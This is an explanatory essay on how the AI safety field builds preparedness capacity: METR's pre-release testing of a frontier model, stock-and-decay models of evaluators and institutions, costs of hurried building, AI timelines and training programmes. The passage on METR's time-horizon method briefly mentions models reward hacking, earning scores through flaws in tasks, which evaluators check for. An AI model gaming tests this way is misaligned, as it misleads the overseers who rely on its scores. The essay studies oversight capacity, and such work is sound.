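# What preparedness capacity for AI safety consists of

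## What preparedness capacity is and why it is built early

AI safety is the research, testing and oversight meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system escapes its developers' control. A demand spike is a sudden, large rise in the need for this work. A new law, an accident or a jump in AI models' abilities can cause one. Preparedness capacity is the people, organisations, tools, relationships and knowledge that the field already has in place when a demand spike comes. Some of this capacity takes years to build, while a demand spike may leave only weeks to respond.

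### One evaluation and what stood behind it

In September 2026 METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models and assesses risks at AI companies, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its developer, Anthropic, released it. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research and development, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR (2026) reported that its capability testing used five tasks and ran over ten business days through an API, a channel that outside software uses to send requests to a model. One task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. Another tests reasoning about conceptual arguments.

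Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which reports the company's own tests, says the model is far from substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and that external testing produced consistent findings. The card makes only modest use of the external testing. METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not set out to check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

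Ten business days is enough time to run tests but hardly enough to invent them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps of a different test, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. Staff first set up access and work out how the model behaves. They then use a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. Next they run every task in a larger set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these take a day, but the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repair. Finally, several people check the runs that look like reward hacking, in which a model earns its score through a flaw in the task. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, even though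 METR already has the tasks and has paid skilled professionals to make timed attempts at most of them.

The September job therefore relied on things that nobody could have produced in the ten days, and these make up the six parts of preparedness capacity. METR already had trained staff who could choose tasks relevant to the question and tell a real success from a false one. It was a working organisation, with staff on the payroll and someone authorised to sign an agreement. (METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so it needs funding other than fees to keep those staff employed between jobs.) It also had research tools and infrastructure, some of which it had used recently. In July METR (2026) had published work on the NanoGPT speedrun, estimating that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human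 labour. Three weeks before the Opus 5.5 report, it published an evaluation that had used the budget version of the speedrun to test another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

Preparedness capacity also includes trust between institutions and professional networks, which are the contacts through which someone outside a company learns whom to ask. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR (2026) relied on scores from 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the company's team on AI R&D. The terms of the evaluation reflected trust between the two organizations. Anthropic let METR probe a model it had not yet released, and METR, working under an unpaid agreement, let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. A reader may reasonably consider the evaluation less independent because Anthropic could edit the summary.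 METR's access followed years of earlier work. It lists fifteen evaluation reports going back to March 2023, including this one, and it produced twelve of them in partnership with developers. The sixth part of preparedness capacity is codified knowledge, which is knowledge recorded so that others can use it, such as METR's published methods and analysis code.

This supply runs short even in ordinary months. METR gives limited capacity as a reason for skipping some releases, and its time-horizon page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it has not measured. Meanwhile, demand has grown. In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how evaluations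 go wrong and who hold no equity in the company they examine, which rules out many people with the right skills.

### Three questions about each part

Whether to build a part of preparedness capacity early depends on whether it decays, whether it compounds, and whether money can buy it quickly.

A part's stock is the amount of it that exists at a given time, and its decay rate is the share of that stock lost in a year if nobody maintains it. If a stock decays by a fifth each year, keeping it at the same level requires replacing that fifth every year. This loss can happen even when the stock itself has not deteriorated. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current collection of tasks, because models had become too capable for those tasks.

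Some parts of preparedness capacity compound, meaning that the existing stock helps produce more of itself, as when experienced evaluators train new ones. Starting early helps these parts far more than it helps parts that grow by the same amount each year. What money can buy at short notice depends on lead time, the time between deciding to build something and being able to use it. A large grant in September could have bought METR more computing power within the ten days, and perhaps some contractors, but not the eleven earlier partnerships.

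### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when an hour of work does most to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy humanity or its future. He began with a reason to wait, which is that the further off a threat is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood or the best way to tackle it. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the most critical danger, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more, in which case she could have achieved more by waiting.

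Four effects pull the other way.

- Course setting means finding out that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and turning it. The gain is larger the sooner the turn comes.
- Self-improvement covers education, better organisation and the like. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep.
- Growth is labour spent on getting more labour later. Ord suggests that an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred later hours, at least until the most easily persuaded people have joined and growth levels off.
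- Serial depth is the number of stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Where research has many such stages, extra people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

Ord was least certain of serial depth, since the examples he knew from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most. He also warned that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might have had ten times as much. Even if those figures are wrong, the direction of his argument holds as long as people in 2014 could foresee the usefulness of more capable, better organised colleagues more reliably than the right experiment.

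This is why nearsightedness affects general-purpose resources least. Ord's examples are political influence, advocates for the cause, money and earning potential, all of which people can use for whatever the last important steps turn out to be. The six parts of preparedness capacity differ in how easily they can be redirected. A researcher who can design a sound experiment can move to a new subject, but a test written for one capability can't be used for another, and a good relationship with one company loses most of its use if that company is no longer among the leaders.

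Money is the most flexible resource on Ord's list, and it grows when invested. Saving it to spend when the spike comes is the best preparation only if funders can then turn it into evaluators, organisations and access fast enough. Where they cannot, they have to convert some of it early and accept the risk of buying the wrong thing.

Ord made exceptions for some early direct research, which he valued for its effect on direction and growth. Work on a specific problem can show whether a risk is credible, or give a subject the academic standing that later attracts many more researchers.

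### How much time is left

In 2014, Ord advised giving priority to direction, self-improvement and growth in the next decade. He drew on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. That decade is now over, so someone who applied his essay mechanically today could conclude that the time for building capacity has passed.

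In March 2026, Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, and gave his own forecast for transformative AI. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance on either side. He argues that the range should be this wide because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to dismiss most of them, and many of them hold wide distributions themselves.

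Suppose a project takes L years to have an effect, is worth V if it does so before transformative AI arrives, and is worth nothing otherwise. Its expected value is V × (1 − F(L)), where F(L) is the probability that transformative AI arrives within L years. Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts F(5) at about one in five, so the book's expected value is about 80% of V, and it beats a project with an immediate effect if its V is more than 1.25 times as large. A twelve-year project, which would take effect at his median date for transformative AI, needs a V twice as large.

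Ord thinks that slow projects often clear such bars, especially those that compound. He cites AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners. He also cites Giving What We Can, a charitable-giving organisation that he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have joined. Both successes were picked in hindsight, so they are weak evidence about how often such ventures fail. Ord's general estimate is more cautious. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that it comes too late. However, he also notes that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, which raises the value of direct work done today.

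Others have expected the decisive period within a year or two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and said a month later that a similar level of capability would almost certainly arrive by 2030. For anyone sure of a two-year wait, F(5) equals 1, and a five-year project has no value however large its payoff. In practice, the two camps differ in how much probability they leave for later years, and even people known for early dates can leave a good deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has forecast when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His forecast peaks in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval that extends beyond 2050. On those numbers, a four-year project keeps about half its value.

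Current testing does not settle the matter. In its November observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, METR (2026) judged it unlikely, though with uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI R&D. If that is right, the threshold has not yet been reached, but such an uncertain judgement gives little reason to count on ten more years.

Ord accepts that governments, academics and civil society should hedge more against an early arrival of transformative AI, when the world would be least prepared. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety are hedging enough, perhaps too much, though he admits that he cannot see everything they are doing. In any case, preparedness capacity is more likely than his book to help if timelines are short, because much of it is useful before it is complete. A training programme that would take ten years to reach full size may still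 produce some researchers in its second year. A law or an accident can also cause a demand spike before transformative AI arrives, and there may be several such spikes.

### Crunch time

The extreme version of nearsightedness is the view that most work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, will happen in the last few months or years before AI reaches human level, because only then will researchers have the relevant systems and get quick feedback from experiments. Alignment researchers were already discussing this idea in 2021. The final period is called "crunch time". If the view is right, the years before crunch time are mainly useful for preparing the people who will work during it. They will need access to the leading systems, and positions from which their results can reach the models that companies deploy. They should already have studied the necessary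 fields, practised adopting new tools quickly, and worked together long enough to trust one another.

The period may not take that form. *What's going on with crunch time*, an essay from January 2023, treats it more generally as a concentrated period of important decisions about transformative AI, and lists several ways events could fail to fit that description. The most important decisions may already have been made. They may come in separate bursts, or at different times for people in government and people in AI companies. The length of the crunch also matters, since one lasting a day would call for different preparations from one lasting five years. Some preparation, such as learning new tools or writing plans for particular events, is useful in most of these cases.

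Crunch time is also a signal to switch from improving one's position to acting directly, and someone has to give that signal. Some people would turn to alignment only once the period had begun. But a single company may hold the decisive information, and the 2023 essay reports no known work on what concrete signs would mark the start. In *Is it crunch time yet*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant saw no consensus that it had arrived, even among people who think about the problem a great deal, but acknowledged that some organisations would say it had. If nobody settles beforehand who decides and on what evidence, the argument over whether to declare crunch time could use up much of the time the declaration was meant to save.

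One way to prepare is to decide in advance what will trigger an emergency response. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government write plans for specific AI emergencies, define the red lines that would activate them, and rehearse the response in regular drills. A dedicated unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company's AI is already speeding up its research tenfold, and alarmed employees do not know whom to contact. The paper therefore also proposes a staffed hotline and auditors based inside the companies. The theft of a model is a fairly clear trigger, but a gradual acceleration of research has no obvious point at which to raise the alarm.

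Capacity that is already in use depends less on anyone declaring an emergency. METR tested Opus 5.5 because Anthropic had another model to release, and it could begin without such a declaration.

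## How capacity grows, decays and resists hurry

METR could start testing Opus 5.5 at once because it had spent years building the capacity to do so. The amount of capacity depends on how much people add each year and how much is lost. The management paper *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) compares a company's know-how to the water in a bathtub. Research spending flows in through the tap, and know-how that goes out of date drains through a leak. The owner can turn the tap in a moment, but the water level takes time to change. Similarly, a funder can double a budget in a day but can't double the number of experienced evaluators that quickly.

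Dierickx and Cool argued that successful companies are protected from imitators partly because some assets have no market, so a rival has to accumulate its own, which can be slow. Anyone who starts building preparedness capacity after a demand spike has begun is in the same position as that rival.

### The stock equation

Let K be the stock, I the amount that people add to it each year, and d its decay rate. Then

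dK/dt = I − dK

The left side is the speed at which the stock changes, and on the right dK means d times K. The stock stops changing when additions equal losses, so its steady level is K = I/d. If additions stop altogether, a stock that starts at K₀ falls to K₀ × e^(−dt) after t years. It reaches half its starting size when e^(−dt) = 1/2, which gives a half-life of ln 2/d, or about 0.69/d. (The loss applies continuously to a shrinking stock, so a rate of 50% takes away 39% in the first year, and a rate of 10% takes away 9.5%.)

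Suppose that a field starts with nothing and adds ten units a year, which could be ten trained evaluators or ten working tests.

| | Decay of 10% a year | Decay of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 6.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Stock after 2 years | 18 | 13 |
| Stock after 10 years | 63 | 20 |
| Steady level | 100 | 20 |
| Left from the steady level after 3 years without additions | 74 | 4 |

The two stocks are still close after two years, and the difference in decay shows up later. The steady level is the yearly additions divided by the decay rate (I/d), so halving the decay rate raises it as much as doubling the additions. An organisation that loses half its staff each year may therefore gain more by retaining them than by spending more on recruitment.

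Fast decay also makes it easier to catch up. At an annual decay rate of d, a stock that starts from zero reaches 90% of its steady level in about 2.3/d years, which is 23 years at 10% decay but under five at 50%. Knott, Bryce and Posen (2003), in *On the Strategic Accumulation of Intangible Assets*, found this pattern in the pharmaceutical industry. Companies' stocks of intangible assets reached a steady state rather quickly, so a newcomer could catch up just by matching an established company's investment until then. For AI safety, this means a late start on a fast-decaying part of capacity does only temporary damage, provided the newcomer has those few years.

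Few people have tried to put decay rates on AI safety capacity. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) does so in a model of how funders should spread their spending over the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI). It uses a decay rate of 25% a year for influence over AI development (a half-life of 2.8 years), because the companies that safety advocates can influence may lose their importance, and 3% a year for research (a half-life of about 23 years). Both rates are guesses that Cook made after at least five minutes' thought on each, and sometimes no more. The 90% interval for influence covers half-lives from about three months to nearly five years. The research rate also combines technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models, even though researchers can leave the field within a week and published papers remain available.

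### When a stock adds to itself

To include compounding, write I = I₀ + gK, where I₀ is what outsiders add each year and g is what each existing unit adds. If g is 15%, every twenty evaluators produce three more a year. The equation becomes

dK/dt = I₀ + (g − d)K

Suppose a stock of capacity gains I₀ units a year from outside, adds to itself at rate g and decays at rate d. When g is smaller than d, the stock levels off at I₀/(d − g). When the two are equal, it grows by I₀ every year. It grows exponentially only when g exceeds d, eventually at a rate of g − d. With ten outside additions a year and g at 15%, a stock that decays at 10% eventually grows by 5% a year and doubles about every fourteen years. If the same stock decayed at 50%, it would level off at about 29 units. A training programme can therefore be good at producing new trainers and still fail to grow exponentially because people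 leave too fast.

Dierickx and Cool used the term "asset mass efficiencies" for cases where already having a lot of an asset makes it easier to add more. For example, a company that already knows a lot is often better placed to make the next breakthrough. Sometimes the benefit appears only above a critical mass. Their example was a company setting up dealers in a new region, where getting a first foothold is one of the hardest parts. Growth in one stock can also depend on the level of another, which they called "interconnectedness". Companies that get product ideas from their customers find it harder to develop technology without a large service network. Similarly, an evaluation team learns little without access to models.

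Compounding takes time to matter. Starting from nothing, with ten outside additions a year and 10% decay, the stock reaches 26 units after three years without compounding and 32 with g at 15%. After twenty years, it reaches 86 without compounding and 344 with it. Someone who expects the spike in three years should therefore care much more about I₀ than about g. The essay *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* uses the same mechanism to argue that people may be able to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more if AI arrives later, since money, researchers and knowledge would have more time to multiply.

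Exponential growth ends because g falls as the stock rises. Ord pointed out that movements run out of people who are easy to persuade. Fundraisers also run out of easy donors, and experienced researchers have limited time for mentoring. Cook and Corlouer add that each new researcher has more existing work to read before contributing, and that influence costs more as other groups compete for it. They guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that this figure would eventually fall to 2%.

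One simple way to include such limits is to replace g with g(1 − K/M), where M is the size at which the stock can no longer add to itself. Without outside additions, growth then stops at K = M(1 − d/g). With g at 15% and d at 10%, that is only a third of M, so the stock can stop growing while many suitable people remain outside it. Ord suggests thinking of growth that soon plateaus as a lasting improvement. For example, an organisation that learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000 has gained a great deal, even if the figure never rises again.

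### What hurry costs

Dierickx and Cool illustrated time-compression diseconomies with a story in which a British lord tells an American visitor that his lawn took good soil, fine seed, daily watering and five centuries of upkeep. They argued that students may likewise learn less in a one-year business degree than in a two-year one, even if the school doubles everything except the time. In research, they argued, steady spending over a period adds more know-how than twice the yearly spending over half the period. The mechanism is diminishing returns to the other inputs when time is held fixed.

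A simple curve shows what this can do to a budget:

cost = C₀ × (T₀/T)^a, for T no shorter than T_min

C₀ is the cost of building something at an unhurried pace over T₀ years, T is the time actually available, and a sets how steeply the cost rises as time shrinks. T_min is the time below which no amount of money is enough. The curve is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to AI safety. Suppose a team of auditors costs $10 million to build over four years, a is 1, and T_min is nine months. Building the team in two years costs $20 million, and building it in one costs $40 million. Yearly spending rises even faster, from $2.5 million over four years to $40 million over one. With six months' notice, the team can't be built at any price. If a were zero, the total would be $10 million for any schedule longer than nine months.

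The curve follows from diminishing returns. Suppose spending x a year adds x^η units a year to the stock, with η below 1 and no decay. To build K units in T years, a funder must spend (K/T)^(1/η) a year. Multiplying by T gives total spending proportional to (1/T)^(1/η − 1), so a = 1/η − 1. In *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky likewise derived time-compression diseconomies from diminishing returns to effort, using a formal model of competing companies.

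Cook and Corlouer used an η of 0.3 for AI safety research and 0.2 for influence. Ignoring any effect of the existing stock, those figures imply that halving the time multiplies the cost of research by five and the cost of influence by sixteen. But their 90% interval for the research figure runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so the research multiplier could be anywhere from 1.6 to 512, which is too wide a range to base a budget on.

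The curve also applies only if the builder knows what to buy. Dierickx and Cool used the term "causal ambiguity" for the problem that even a company that owns a valuable stock may be unable to identify everything that went into it. In pharmaceuticals, many companies spend heavily on research and only a few have major successes. A funder who copies the visible features of a successful evaluation team, such as its size and salaries, could miss whatever made it work.

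### Evidence on hurried building

Dierickx and Cool cited studies from the 1960s to support their claim about research. Later evidence is more mixed, and the largest challenge comes from the oil and gas industry. In *Time compression (dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) estimated how cost changed with speed in 459 investment projects around the world between 1997 and 2010. On average, finishing a project a month sooner would have saved the company $6.3 million. Only 12% of the projects showed time-compression diseconomies. Going faster would have cut costs in the other 88%, meaning that *a* in the curve was negative.

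Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida conclude only that the diseconomies are less common than the literature had assumed. Most of the companies were simply slow, though larger ones and those with more experienced managers or more investment in research made better use of time. The curve above describes a builder who wastes nothing, whereas an organisation that takes six months to approve a contract can probably go faster at no extra cost. The result is a reason to doubt the claim that AI safety organisations can't speed up without spending much more, since some of their delay may be ordinary inefficiency.

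Using data on oil and gas facilities from 1996 to 2005, Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung (2015) argued in *The right speed and its value* that a company usually has an optimal speed of investment, which is higher for a company with more built-in capability for speed. They also found that this capability raised a company's value. For a field that expects demand to spike, the ability to expand quickly may be worth building in advance.

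Fertility clinics are a closer model than an oil platform for a team that learns from its cases, and they provide better evidence for time-compression diseconomies. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) studied clinics in the United Kingdom that offered in-vitro fertilisation. The fastest-growing clinics improved their success rates more slowly and gained less from added experience than slower-growing ones. The penalty was larger for clinics that mainly treated complex cases and smaller for those that employed someone to coordinate the different specialists. AI evaluations are often complex and need several kinds of specialist, so a fast-growing evaluator has reason to expect a similar penalty and to hire a coordinator early. This is only an analogy, however, and a clinic can count its successes far more easily than an evaluator can.

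American startups that began to scale early were also more likely to fail, according to research by Saerom Lee and J. Daniel Kim that appears in the Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup*. They examined 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 companies and treated a company's first attempt to hire a manager or salesperson as the start of scaling. Companies that scaled early ran fewer experiments on their products. These are correlations, and weaker companies may have chosen to hire early. Still, the findings fit the idea that hiring in a hurry can commit an organisation to a plan it hasn't tested.

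### Where extra money stops helping

Hurrying can add a lot to the cost of the work or nothing at all, depending on what is holding the work up. In *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, Almeida Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018) used a simulation of stocks and flows to trace this cost to three features of how a resource accumulates: productivity, cycle time and limits on absorption. For AI safety, it is useful to separate the cases by what a funder could do about them.

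Some steps have to follow one another, a problem Ord called serial depth. Suppose a new testing method needs a pilot, a redesign and a full trial, each lasting four months. If extra staff can shorten only the trial, and by no more than half, the project takes ten months instead of twelve, however many people the funder adds. Money can pay for several designs at once in case one fails, but the redesign still has to wait for the pilot's results. These unavoidable waits set the minimum time on the cost curve. The remedy is to finish as many of the steps as possible before anyone needs the result.

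A scarce input causes a different problem. Suppose that a hundred people can lead an audit of a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable models) and that a new law creates jobs for 150. Pay rises until employers give up on fifty of the jobs. A rich employer can still fill every post in a month, but each hire leaves a vacancy somewhere else. Until new people have trained, the extra spending does little for the field beyond raising salaries. To avoid this, funders have to enlarge the supply before demand spikes, and a funder who looks only at its own grantees could easily miss the shortage. Even an employer that finds the staff can absorb only so many at a time, since newcomers take up existing staff's attention.

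Some capacity takes time to build, however large the budget. An auditor can't acquire a five-year record of accurate reports in one year by writing five times as many, because clients and governments want to know how it behaves as circumstances change. Dierickx and Cool made this point about reputations, which companies build by following consistent policies. They quoted the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that someone who has to buy trust already has doubts about the purchase. The same limit applies to any finding about duration, such as whether a safeguard still works after two years of use. A new auditor can borrow some credibility by hiring people with good records or by working under an established institution. Otherwise it has to start early, even if only on a small scale.

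### The cost of building too early

Earlier is not always better, because a stock that is ready s years before anyone needs it shrinks to e^(−ds) of its original size by then if nobody maintains it.

| Years ready before the need | Left at 10% decay | Left at 50% decay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 5 | 61% | 8% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.7% |

The audit team in the earlier example costs $10 million to build at an unhurried pace and $40 million in a one-year rush. If the team is ready five years too soon and its capacity decays at 10% a year, a funder who wants full capacity at the date of need must start with a larger team, which costs $16.5 million. That is still much cheaper than the rush. At 50% decay, the larger team costs $122 million, so it is better to wait and then rush. Building early and rushing cost the same if the team is ready 13.9 years early at 10% decay, or 2.8 years early at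 50%.

Maintaining capacity is usually better than building extra and letting it decay. If the funder can replace losses at the original price, upkeep costs $1 million a year at 10% decay and $5 million at 50%. Over five years, construction and upkeep together cost $15 million or $35 million, both less than the cost of the rush.

Funders seldom know when a spike will come. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world matters for the field's whole portfolio of work. A funder can still compare the yearly cost of upkeep with the yearly chance of a spike. Leaving aside interest and the first $10 million, permanent readiness is cheaper than rushing each time if the yearly chance of a spike exceeds 2.5% when capacity decays by 10% a year, or 12.5% when it decays by 50%. These thresholds leave out any harm done during the year it takes to assemble a team,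 and they assume that a year's notice is enough. If the notice is shorter than the minimum time needed to build the capacity, rushing is not an option, and the value of readiness is the full value of the capacity.

A steady decay rate also doesn't account for sudden losses. Xerox had built a large service network for its photocopiers when Canon entered the market with machines that needed much less servicing. As Dierickx and Cool described it, part of the network lost its value even though Xerox had maintained it. Safety capacity designed around one kind of AI model could lose its value in the same way.

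Holding money back avoids both kinds of loss, and Cook and Corlouer's model includes a reason to do so. It allows for a "fire alarm", a clear warning that AGI is about to arrive, after which funders spend as much as they can. With a six-month alarm in which funders could spend 10% of their money, the outcome was 36% better than with no alarm. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it was 56% better. The alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, even though it gives funders a reason to save. Cook and Corlouer tentatively advised funders to spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated the actual rate at the time to be 3% at most.

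## Trained people

The people funders would want to hire after a fire alarm take months to years to train, depending on the job. A good programmer can learn to run someone else's safety experiment in a few months, but no course reliably teaches people to decide which experiments are worth running.

### Five kinds of people and how they learn

Engineers who carry out specified work have the clearest training route. ARENA, a course in London, teaches the machine-learning skills that safety research uses, such as building evaluations and studying a model's internal workings. The five-week course that ended in June received 571 applications, and 26 people completed it (ARENA, 2026). On average, they rated their skill at evaluating language models at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it, and they guessed that learning everything alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. For many of them, the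 course came on top of a long education, since twelve held doctorates or were working towards them.

The usual next step is a fellowship that pairs a junior researcher with an experienced mentor. MATS (2026) runs one in Berkeley and London, and scheduled its autumn programme for the ten weeks from 28 September to 4 December. Someone who applied to ARENA in February could have finished both programmes about ten months later. MATS fellows can also apply for a further six to twelve months of funded research.

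Some engineering jobs remain out of reach even then. For example, people who build safeguards into a company's products have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that nobody can study this work outside the leading companies. The work also requires senior software skills, which people usually acquire over years in industry.

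A research lead chooses the question, directs others and judges the result. This requires "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and scope projects without constant guidance, which MATS describes as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. Organisations said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Marius Hobbhahn's path to leading research took eight years, though much of that was general education that many people outside the field already have. He was given Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, started safety research on the side in 2022, paused his doctorate to join MATS in early 2023, and then founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research.

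Evaluators with domain knowledge can come from existing professions. A virologist or a security tester has spent years learning things that AI safety programmes don't teach, and mainly needs to learn about AI. ARENA covers evaluations in one week. BlueDot, a non-profit, offers introductory courses of 25 to 40 hours on technical AI safety, governance or biosecurity. But specialists can find the field hard to enter. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the main entry routes are fellowships for people early in their careers. MATS opened its biosecurity track only this autumn.

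Managers are scarcer still, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide by 80,000 Hours. It says the field has many early-career people but few seasoned managers, and that experienced staff sometimes have to manage when they would be more useful doing something else. The guide cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, which run training programmes, that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026 but only around 300 fellows of other kinds. When the policy institute IAPS advertised a three-month fellowship, thousands of people applied, but only a few qualified candidates applied for a job helping to run it. Management skills transfer from other industries, but newcomers still have to learn which organisations do what, and why, before they can make good decisions.

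Policy and legal specialists learn part of their trade at university and much of the rest inside government. MATS heard that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Political timing and working with opponents are harder to teach, and people mostly learn them through internships and mentors. MATS did fewer interviews about governance, so it has less evidence here. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day bootcamps with a governance track, which can explain the subject but are too short to provide that experience. Some government posts also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

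### How many there are

No official body counts the people who work on AI safety. The usual estimates come from one person, who put the total at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, according to the forum discussion *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth implied by the totals | Yearly growth stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
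| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Both | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | none given |

For the 2025 figures, the compiler listed 70 technical organisations and 45 others, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess at the number of staff in each. The stated growth rates come from curves fitted to 2010–2025, so slow growth in the early years lowers them. The curve for non-technical staff is a straight line, which has no single percentage growth rate because the same yearly increase is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

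The early figures are also too high. The spreadsheet gives each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. The total therefore rises only when a new organisation opens. The spreadsheet shows about 50 technical researchers in 2015, but someone who was around at the time remembered 30 at most.

The rates implied by the totals, by contrast, overstate growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that already existed in 2022 but that the earlier count missed. The two methods still give similar rates for technical staff, but their rates for non-technical staff differ too much for either to be much use for planning.

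Both totals are probably too low, because they mostly cover organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Readers pointed out missing Chinese institutes and academics who work on safety without using the label. Some errors inflate the totals, though. One organisation appears twice, and a Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, although a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

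The largest gap may be inside the AI companies. The spreadsheet lists 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* of about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Mentat notes that her count doesn't define safety work.

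Research papers suggest a similar undercount. An AI model, using titles and abstracts, classified 0.3% of the papers accepted at the main machine-learning conferences in 2019 as safety papers, and 8.3% at the two held so far in 2026. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text had a clear link to a known safety organisation or funder.

There are only round figures for 2026. In October Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, said in an interview on BlueDot's blog that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full time to make AI go well. We can't calculate a growth rate by comparing that with 1,100, because Erwan may be counting people the spreadsheet left out. BlueDot says in *Startup studio* that the field needs 100,000 people by 2030. To get there from 2,500 at the end of 2026, the field would have to grow by about 150% a year for four years.

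### Whether programmes bring people in

Plenty of people apply for AI safety training. MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in its summer fellowship. BlueDot trained 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and more than 10,000 have now taken its courses. A funder deciding whether to pay for more places needs to know how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

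In 2023, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%.

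These answers show that many people went through the programmes on their way into the field and remember them as important. They can't show what those people would have done otherwise. The survey has no comparison group, because it left out people who attended the same university groups and then went to work on something else. Coefficient funds so many of the entry routes that most newcomers might pass through one even if none of the routes changed anyone's plans. Coefficient was also evaluating its own grants, partly by questioning staff in a field that depends heavily on its money.

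A training programme can easily get credit for jobs it didn't lead to. When ARENA's course ended in June, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

BlueDot has better evidence, because it could compare what people did with the plans they described when they applied. Of 342 people from an early course in 2022, 123 later worked roughly full time on AI safety, including 18 who were already doing so before the course. Of the other 105, 85 had wanted to enter the field from the start, and 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career. BlueDot believes that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course. They make up at most 6% of the class, far less than the 36% who later worked in AI safety. The course's effect could be larger, though, because some of the 85 might have given up without it.

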